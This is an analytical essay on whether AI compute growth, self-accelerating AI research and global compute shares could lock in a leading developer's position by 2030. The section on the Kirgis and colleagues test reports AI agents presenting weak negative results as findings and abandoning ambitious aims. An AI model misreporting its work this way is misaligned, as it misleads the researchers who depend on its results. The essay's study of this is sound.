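Measured growth in computing power slowed after 2023 but has not clearly slowed further. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with roughly six times in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. Developers are also getting more out of each chip. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6 times.

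In a 2024 study, Epoch projected that developers could devote the equivalent of 100 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip at the time, to a single training run by 2030. The world's stock passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s in January 2026 (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*). If it grew 2.2-fold each year, it would reach about 350 million in January 2030. One company would then need more than a quarter of the world's chips for a run of the projected size, which is possible but demanding.

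Construction time also slows growth. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Second and Ho (2025) estimate that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year between planning and use. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Investors who want to see returns before funding the next step have to wait longer each time. A trillion-dollar stock of compute would arrive around 2030 on OpenAI's trend, but around 2035 with these delays. The estimate is rough, and the first stage of Colossus, a data centre in Tennessee, took only 122 days. But Microsoft cut its 2026 investment plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

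### Data and training time

Developers first train a model on existing text, a stage called pretraining, and the supply of text is finite. In a 2024 study, Epoch estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion words. Allowing for images, video, repetition and differences in quality, it expected there to be enough data by 2030 for training runs of between 6 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^32 operations.

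In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argued that data would run short sooner because many newer models activate only a small part of their parameters for each word. These sparse models use compute more efficiently but need more text. Nesov considered 240 tokens (words or pieces of words) per active parameter plausible for a very sparse model. Training compute C is roughly six times the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of tokens D, so at this ratio D = √(40C). A run of 4 × 10^27 operations would need 400 trillion tokens, and one of 5 × 10^28 would need 1,400 trillion. The largest datasets that developers had disclosed held 36 to 40 trillion. Repeating text up to about five times works nearly as well as using fresh text, but the larger run would need fourteen repetitions of a 100-trillion-token dataset, which probably would not work as well.

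80,000 Hours argues that reinforcement learning has largely solved the shortage of training data. A model can attempt a hundred thousand math problems, and developers can train the next model on the correct solutions. This works where software can check the answers, so data is more likely to limit which abilities models gain than how much compute companies can use.

Developers have also increased training compute by letting runs last longer. Epoch AI found that training time had grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020 and accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. Training time should reach that limit around 2027, though the estimate ranges from 2025 to 2029.

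### Nesov's calculation

Nesov's main argument concerns money, and it follows the cost of the largest training systems.

| Year | Training system | Operations per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips (GPT-4) | 7.2 × 10^18 | not given |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 1.0 × 10^20 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | projection | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140 billion |
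| 2030 | projection | not given | $770 billion |

Between 2022 and 2026, compute grew about 160-fold, or by a factor of 3.55 a year. Compute per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.4 a year, and the rest of the growth came from larger budgets. From 2024 to 2026, the cost of a system rose by a factor of 2.35 a year. At that rate, the 2028 system is, in Nesov's words, "borderline plausible", while the 2030 system could be built only if AI had become far more valuable by then. If budgets stop rising, compute will grow by a factor of 1.4 a year, and repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022–2028 would take another 22 years.

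The exact growth rate has little effect on when the limit is reached. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives cost growth of 1.9 times a year. At that rate, the cost of a system would rise from $25 billion in 2026 to about $90 billion in 2028 and pass $770 billion in 2031, only a year later than in Nesov's calculation.

So far Nesov's trend has roughly held. Epoch AI reports that the record for compute in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. New Carlisle cost $35 billion, more than his estimate for 2026, and has about two thirds of the compute he expected. But budgets have grown beyond what he assumed. In the comments on his post, he estimated that the largest companies could invest about $80 billion a year, whereas Amazon plans to invest $220 billion in 2026. A $140 billion system in 2028 now looks affordable, but a $770 billion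 one would still cost more than the four largest spenders together plan to invest this year.

One commenter on the post expected a milder slowdown, with chip production growing by a factor of perhaps 1.3 a year and performance by 1.2, so that total compute grows by 1.56. Nesov accepted a similar figure, based on budgets growing by a factor of 1.1 a year and value for money by 1.4, and moved the end of the second 2,000-fold increase from 2050 to about 2045. Another commenter pointed out that researchers need time to make full use of new compute, so if its growth slows sharply by 2029, progress in AI should become obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032. A third objection is that the slowdown could be sharper, because if spending on chips levels off, so will spending on chip research, and value for money may then grow by a factor of less than 1.4 a year.

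Nesov also doubted that reinforcement learning would make up for slower pretraining. He cited experiments in which trained models beat their untrained versions when each had a few attempts at a problem, but lost when each had many. The untrained versions caught up somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, which suggested that the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Later results count against a strong version of this doubt. In August 2025 the 80,000 Hours article's author forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2026. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all the problems in its hardest tier. Larger base models may have contributed, and mathematical answers can be checked, so Nesov's question about less checkable work remains open.

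### What a slowdown does to the ranking

For 2030 to be a deadline, competitive positions would have to become fixed by then whether AI sustains its own progress or progress slows. If AI sustains its own progress, feedback from its use in research could fix them. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this might happen even without more hardware. If progress slows, the slowdown has two opposite effects on competitors who are behind, although the usual reasoning is that everyone stops roughly where they are.

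If the leader's compute grows by a factor of g each year, a follower L years behind has g^L times less compute, so a follower with R times less is ln R / ln g years behind.

| Annual growth factor | Compute gap from a one-year lag | Lag from a tenfold compute gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3.55 (Nesov, 2022–2026) | 3.55 times | 1.8 years |
| 1.56 (commenter) | 1.56 times | 5.2 years |
| 1.4 (Nesov, flat budgets) | 1.4 times | 6.8 years |
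| 1.25 (Europe 2031, by 2031) | 1.25 times | 10.3 years |

A slowdown helps a follower that can stay one year behind the leader, because the leader's compute advantage shrinks from 3.55 times to 1.4 times. It hurts a follower stuck with a tenth of the leader's compute, which needs almost seven years instead of two to reach the leader's present level. A slowdown therefore fixes positions only if something keeps the ratio between the leader's compute and the follower's constant once growth slows.

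Whether a slowdown changes the ratio between the leader's computing power and its followers' depends on which limit takes effect first. If the limit is money, the biggest spender reaches it first. If the leader's computing power then grows only 1.4 times a year, while a follower with a tenth as much keeps growing 3.55 times a year, the follower catches up in about two and a half years. The leader may also fail. Nesov expects a slowdown in 2029–2030 to make many AI companies "irrelevant or bankrupt", and he doubts that the owners of the largest projects of 2027–2029 will be the strongest companies of 2050. A shortage of chips or power, by contrast, protects companies that have already reserved their supply. The ratio could then hold for years, provided the leaders can keep paying to replace ageing chips and outsiders cannot outbid them.

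For their lead to last, the leaders would also have to keep better algorithms to themselves. 80,000 Hours estimates that better algorithms make a given amount of compute three times as effective each year. If that pace continued and followers obtained the gains immediately, a tenfold gap in compute would amount to a lag of only 1.6 years, even if compute grew by just 40% a year. Algorithmic progress would probably slow as experiments became scarcer, which would lengthen the lag.

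## How AI that does AI research could widen a lead

A developer uses its newest AI model to write code, run experiments and look for improvements, trains a better model with the results, and then uses that model for the next round of research. If each round speeds up the next, a small lead might grow too large for rivals to close. That would require the feedback to be strong and the leader to gain more from it than the follower does.

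### The condition for self-acceleration

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in terms of research effort, software efficiency and model capability. Research effort is the combined work of people, AI agents and experiments. It raises software efficiency, which means developers need less compute to train a model to a given capability. For example, the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had fallen 700-fold by 2026. Software efficiency and training compute together determine a model's capability, and more capable models add to research effort, which closes the loop.

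The standard test of whether AI research would speed itself up uses a number r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the simplest case, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so each doubling of efficiency also doubles monthly research. If r is one, each doubling needs twice as much research as the one before, but the AI also works twice as fast, so every doubling takes the same time. If r is two and the first doubling takes six months, the next takes about four and the one after that three. If r is one half, they take 12 months and then 24. Progress therefore speeds up by itself when r is above one and slows when r is below one.

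If r stayed at two, there would be infinitely many doublings in less than two years. But r would eventually fall, because good ideas would run out or some other input would become scarce.

When research effort grows exponentially, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort triples every year, because staff at leading developers have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. They combine this with an estimate that pretraining efficiency also triples every year, which gives r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. They also list other estimates of efficiency growth, which give very different values of r.

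| What the estimate covers | Efficiency growth per year | r, if effort triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining at frontier scale | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining (used by Cunningham and colleagues) | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All of training, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

These values fall on both sides of one, so past progress does not show whether the loop could sustain itself. Developers have disclosed little about training compute since 2024, which makes the efficiency estimates uncertain. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing much faster, r is lower than the table shows.

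### Experiments need compute

The simplest case leaves out experiments. Researchers test most ideas by training models, and a cleverer or faster researcher does not make a training run finish sooner. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If research needs people (or agents) and experiments in fixed proportions, then at a company that gained a million AI researchers, most of them would be waiting for chips. If good judgement can replace some of the experiments, the shortage matters less. Two of the co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tried to measure how far it can from changes in the relative cost of staff and compute, but their results were inconclusive.

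OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how agents have changed its research, also names compute as a limit that may become more important as other limits ease. One episode in the report supports that view. In August OpenAI restricted work on Astra, then its newest model, for security reasons, and the compute allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers made up about 85% of the decline by switching to other models, so they evidently had more experiments to run than their chips could handle.

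Compute may also determine how much a better algorithm helps. Evidence suggests that past improvements in algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is software efficiency and T is training compute. A developer with T = 100 reaches its maximum capability of 10,000 when A is 100, and raising A further adds nothing. A follower with T = 10 cannot exceed 100, even if it copies all the leader's algorithms. The real bias towards large runs is surely milder, but to the extent that it exists, leaked algorithms do less for a follower with few chips.

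### How the gap can triple while the lag stays the same

Suppose a follower is four months behind and always does what the leader did four months earlier. If we measure progress in months of research at the original pace, the capability gap is also four months. Then the leader's research pace triples. Over the next four months, the leader makes twelve months of progress and the follower makes four, so the gap grows to twelve. The follower's pace then triples too, and the gap stops growing.

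The follower is still four months behind the leader. But on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which had been rising by about 15 points a year, the gap between them would have grown from 5 points to 15.

The result is different if the follower never speeds up:

| Months after the leader speeds up | Gap, follower speeds up after 4 months | Lag | Gap, follower never speeds up | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
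| 0 | 4 | 4 months | 4 | 4 months |
| 4 | 12 | 4 months | 12 | 4 months |
| 12 | 12 | 4 months | 28 | 9 months |
| 24 | 12 | 4 months | 52 | 17 months |

In the second case the lag eventually grows by eight months a year. If the leader is k times as fast as the follower, the lag grows by 1 − 1/k months each month. Even if the follower stops completely, the lag grows by only one month each month, so a follower that was four months behind in November 2026 could be at most three and a half years behind in January 2030.

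No lag observed by 2030 could therefore prove that a position is fixed for ten years. It would be more useful to estimate how long the follower still needs to reach the leader's present level. After 24 months in the second case, the follower needs another 52 months of its own work to get there, much longer than the 17-month lag suggests.

### What has to differ between leader and follower

When AI speeds up AI research, the feedback by itself widens the leader's advantage in capability but does not put the follower further behind in time. A follower that gets the same chips, staff and ideas four months later will make the same progress four months later, however strong the feedback is. The time lag grows only if the follower falls further behind in at least one of these inputs.

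The most obvious way a lead could widen is through a difference in compute. Suppose that both companies have stopped adding chips and that the follower has half the leader's research effort. If doubling the effort doubles the speed of research, the leader does in six months what takes the follower twelve. A follower that starts four months late then finishes ten months late. This disadvantage grows as agents do more of the work, because agents run on chips. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of agent computing a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users were using more than $7,000 worth. A rival with a tenth of the chips could not give its researchers that much agent computing.

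A lead in models can also become a lead in chips, since better models earn more money and attract more investment. Cunningham and colleagues expect these economic loops to be slower than the research loop. They might still affect the lag more, because they change the inputs to research, such as chips.

The leader also needs secrecy. If a company sells full access to its best model, its rivals get a research assistant as good as its own. It can avoid this by holding back the model or its most useful abilities. Zvi points out that companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November report suggest that it also thinks its methods are worth hiding. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, gave both commercial and safety reasons for the redactions, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

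Talent matters as long as agents cannot do all of the research. At OpenAI, people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. As agents take over the rest of the work, these decisions take up more of the researchers' time and limit the pace of research, so a company whose researchers choose better experiments gets more out of the same agents. If AI learned to make these choices well, a company that is behind could use a model in place of the talent it lacks, and compute would become the main difference between companies.

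### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic published the most detailed measure of AI's role in AI research in September 2026. Its R&D Automation Index rates the company's research and development tasks on Epoch AI's scale, from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above. No measured area had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time.

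Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Employees may write more about AI's successes than about the hours they spend correcting it. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company concedes that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. Still, the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large for the method alone to explain, provided Anthropic rated both months the same way.

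If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would take 74% as long, making it 1.35 times as fast rather than 1.26. The true gain may be larger, because AI also helps with much of the remaining work, or smaller, because work that AI does quickly still has to wait for slower steps. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, since engineers could not check code as fast as Claude wrote it.

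OpenAI said on 6 September that it had achieved its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Eight hours of agent work count the same whether they lead to a discovery or a dead end.

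OpenAI's other figures are more informative about what agents can do. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and success rates generally rose between January and July. However, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was still a very small part of the agents' output. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's available compute had also grown a lot, so agents alone do not explain the record.

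Staff surveys suggest larger effects but are harder to trust. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic staff reported a gain of about four times with Claude Mythos Preview. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little evidence, because of its small sample, its framing and coarse questions, and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers. In a 2025 METR experiment, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Surveys can therefore overstate the gains. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument, by focusing on full automation, overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could do all of it.

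### A test on unpublished research questions

Benchmarks measure some research skills more reliably. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the test 15 months later. But neither reproducing a result nor improving a score that software can check requires a model to choose what to investigate.

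Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested this missing part in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so it could not look up the answers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for experiments, and web access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

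The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like those the human researchers had taken, but ruled them out using small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers repeatedly told them that the work was inadequate, they added caveats. They left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, they saw almost all the same failures.

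Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have favoured their own approach to the question. Anonymous review can also mislead, because a developer can submit many AI-written papers and announce only the one that gets in. NeurIPS once gave the same submissions to two committees and found that a rerun would have rejected about half the accepted papers. The evidence from Kirgis and colleagues is therefore more relevant here than the occasional acceptance of an AI-written paper. They tested models from mid-2026 and plan to repeat the test with newer ones.

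### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation using Epoch's index. A doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If r is one, the loop sustains itself when those 4.5 points also double research effort, or about 15% more effort per point.

Cunningham and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's models to estimate how close developers are to the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview is treated as the gain over the whole period, the gain per point is about 9% (ln 4 / 16). At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to reach the threshold. They also consider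 the fourfold figure very likely too high, and a lower figure would put the loop further below the threshold.

The conclusion depends heavily on r. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which the 9% would exceed. If the true gain is twofold instead of fourfold, the figure is 4%, below even this lower threshold. The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful, so the latest models probably add more per point than earlier ones. On this evidence, the threshold has probably not been reached yet, but the margin is uncertain.

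A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up research considerably. If every gain in capability leads to half as much further gain, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2. A loop of that strength would eventually double the pace of progress and hold it there, as long as chips and staff kept growing at their old rate. In general, a loop of strength s multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − s). With an r of one, the 9% figure implies a strength of about 0.56 and a pace 2.3 times as fast as without feedback.

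This helps interpret the roughly twofold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic. If AI's help with research caused all of it and the pace had settled, the loop's strength would be about 0.5, and below one across METR's range of estimates (0.23 to 0.67). However, METR's evidence does not show that the pace has settled, and McCandlish says METR thinks the pace could accelerate further by default. He also says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Cunningham works at METR, so the two results are not fully independent.

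According to Zvi, Anthropic had also estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more six weeks before METR's report, in the system card published with Claude Opus 5.5. In METR's pilot study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Such a tripling now looks more likely because it is at the top of the range in METR's report, although the two measures are not identical.

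A burst of progress could also end by itself. Suppose training a model has two equally expensive parts and AI makes one almost free. The total cost falls by almost half, and further improvements to that part can't reduce it much more. Cunningham and colleagues expect such bursts because AI helps most where software can quickly check the result, as in making code run faster, and less with designing new kinds of models. For the same reason, AI might improve quickly at programming and mathematics without getting much better at most other work.

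### What a breakaway would look like

If a lasting breakaway had begun, the leader's progress would keep getting faster over several generations of models while its chips and staff grew no faster than before. A single doubling of the pace would not be enough to show a breakaway, since a loop of strength 0.5 also produces that. Outsiders cannot check this properly without figures that companies now keep private, such as how fast their software efficiency grows and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and agents. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish both.

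If the leading company were breaking away, some of its research would have moved to AL5, and its agents would be completing the longest tasks with few interventions and doing much of the planning. Agents would also be starting to pass tests like that of Kirgis and colleagues. Measurements published by November 2026 showed none of this. In Naam's data on real work at OpenAI, tasks lengthened slowly, which is further evidence against a breakaway there.

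Such changes would widen one company's lead only if they didn't also happen at its rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI both report that agents took over much more of their research during 2026, so the two seem to be speeding up together more than either is pulling away. Both may still be moving further ahead of developers with far fewer chips. METR has studied the acceleration in this depth only at Anthropic, so nobody outside the companies can say whose research is speeding up most.

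The lag would be among the last things to change. In the example above, it stays at four months for the first four months after the leader speeds up, and reaches nine months only at the end of the first year. The capability gap would widen immediately, but only people who could test the leader's best model would see it. If the leader kept that model for its own researchers, public comparisons would keep showing the old gap.

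## Who holds the computing power and how fast the shares can change

A developer with few chips benefits less from AI-assisted research, so how long today's leaders keep their advantage depends partly on how quickly others could get a larger share of the world's compute. American companies hold most of it by every published count, but estimates of China's share range from 5% to 15%.

### What the shares measure

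Researchers can count chips by the country they are in, the company that owns them or the company that uses them. These counts give different results because an American company may own a data centre in Norway and rent it to a French developer.

Sources also measure computing power in different units. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses H100-equivalents, which compare how many 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second with how many Nvidia's H100 can. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Other sources use gigawatts of power. A whole data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone, so two figures in gigawatts are comparable only if they cover the same equipment.

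China's share varies more than any other with the unit of measurement, because Chinese chips do less computation per watt. Europe 2031 puts it at 11.5% in gigawatts but about 5% in H100-equivalents. The lower figure matches Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

That estimate leaves out smuggled chips and the compute that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. Counting those chips would raise China's share to nearly 10% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide.

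Customs records give a similar result. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, breaks Epoch's figures down by year. The United States received 60–63% of new computing power each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, so its share of the total is still rising.

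*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the United States' share of computing power at 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. Its chart covers about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of what chipmakers had sold by then, so the shares describe known large clusters and not the whole stock. AI Futures Project assumes that in 2026 the United States has 87%, China 11% and all other countries 2%. The 2% looks too low, since Epoch's customs count leaves about 18% for those other countries.

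| Source | What it counts | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues | Known clusters, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 5% (EU) |
| Epoch AI, ownership | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% | not given |
| Epoch AI, customs records | Computing power received since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | not given |
| AI Futures Project | Gigawatts, 2026 | 87% | 11% | under 2% |
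| Europe 2031 | Gigawatts, 2026 | not given | about 11% | about 5% |

### Shares by company

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google alone had about a quarter. These companies rent much of their compute to others, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use.

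Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges around these estimates are wide. DeepMind's, for example, runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Together the five used about 6 million, well under half of the chips in operation. The rest ran other companies' models and recommendation systems for social media and advertising, among other things.

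By these estimates, all the compute in China at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, was only slightly more than OpenAI used. China could still compete at the frontier. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that a country short of compute can concentrate enough of it on one important project. But the shortage limits how many developers can work at the frontier, how many models they can train at once and how many customers they can serve.

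### From revenue to compute and back

In the economic loop, better models bring in revenue that pays for more compute, which is used to develop the next models. This loop ran very quickly at Anthropic in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. Anthropic's spending on compute reportedly doubled in the next quarter, from about $3 billion to $6 billion.

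Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A company's share of compute can therefore change with a single contract, without anyone making or moving a chip. A company can also lose share if it cannot pay for its compute, because that compute then becomes available to a rival.

OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, as in an illustration by Epoch AI, their combined share would grow by a third each year. It would rise from 20% to 40% in about two and a half years and pass 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the chip industry.

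Developers outside the United States have much less revenue to reinvest. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI. A government can make up the difference with subsidies, but it has to keep paying them for as long as its developers lack customers.

### Where the supply chain narrows

A few suppliers control the hardest steps in chipmaking, so money alone does not produce more chips. TSMC makes the processors with ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make this memory. In the last step, advanced packaging, a manufacturer mounts processors and memory side by side on a base with thousands of tiny connections.

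Any of these steps can hold up the others. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that two AI chips may need very different amounts of memory and packaging, so sales figures do not show which part is scarce. Finished chips also need power, and Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centres will be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028.

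Most AI compute is in the United States, but much of the equipment needed to make more comes from the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. This puts the United States at risk, though Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply.

### How far behind China's chips are

Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the same figures, and 5% for 2025. The projections use deliberately generous assumptions that Huawei will make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's assumed output doubles, but the percentage falls because Nvidia's total computing power grows faster.

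A later estimate from Epoch AI, which has no chips or models to sell, supports the figure for 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips, equal in computing power to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips would then have just under 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's, or 6% at the upper end of the uncertainty range. Google's chips widen the gap. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice Huawei's expected output for the year.

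Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei. Its 2025 flagship used processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign parts to run out in 2026. Chinese memory production is growing quickly, so Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory should shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But by then Nvidia's chips will deliver nine times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's. Together, these advantages multiply to about 99 times, so Huawei would still produce only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia if it used only Chinese memory. If it smuggled in ten times China's own supply, it would reach about 11%.

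Lithography limits how powerful each chip can be. ASML cannot sell EUV lithography machines to China, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese ones until after 2030. SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's processors, must use older machines, and its best process fits half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips. Heffernan quotes an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that 26% of SMIC's chips at this level work, compared with 90% at TSMC. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits, but its first AI chip built this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

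These figures cover the chips China can make, but it can also buy foreign ones. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* reports that Nvidia still supplied 55% of the AI chips shipped in China in 2025. China's share of compute therefore depends heavily on American export rules and Beijing's willingness to buy. According to Heffernan, Chinese regulators have told new data-centre projects with state funding to use only domestic chips.

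### The case for China

Heffernan, a market commentator, believes energy will decide the contest. China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. With abundant power, Huawei can make up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips, while a comparable Nvidia rack has 72.

However, Heffernan estimates that by the end of 2026, all the chips Huawei has made since 2025 will be able to use at most a tenth of China's data-centre capacity. On that estimate, China has more power than its chips can use, and more power stations would not raise its share of compute. China's energy supply would become an advantage if a power shortage stopped American companies from using the chips they buy, or if Chinese factories became able to make far more chips.

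Futurum, a technology consultancy, expects those factories to catch up sooner. Its *Escape Velocity* predicts that China will become self-sufficient in AI processors in 2027–2028 and in advanced memory in 2028. It cites Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips, which rose nearly fourteenfold in nine quarters. But some of that growth came from chips with foreign processors and memory, which Huawei cannot count on in future. Epoch's estimate, which follows each component separately, is the better guide to the next few years.

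The price of Chinese chips is less of an obstacle. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's latest chip costs $20,000, half as much as Nvidia's B300. At those prices, Nvidia's chip offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips offer the same data transfer speed per dollar. That speed limits many tasks when a model is answering users.

By official figures, China's AI compute is also growing rapidly. It reached 2,592 exaflops in September 2026, 146% more than a year before, and is officially forecast to reach nearly 10,000 by 2030, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). An exaflop is 10^18 operations per second. If the count uses 16-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, the 2026 total equals about 2.6 million H100s. The forecast implies that growth will slow to between 40% and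 50% a year. Even by its own government's figures, China is not about to overtake the United States in compute.

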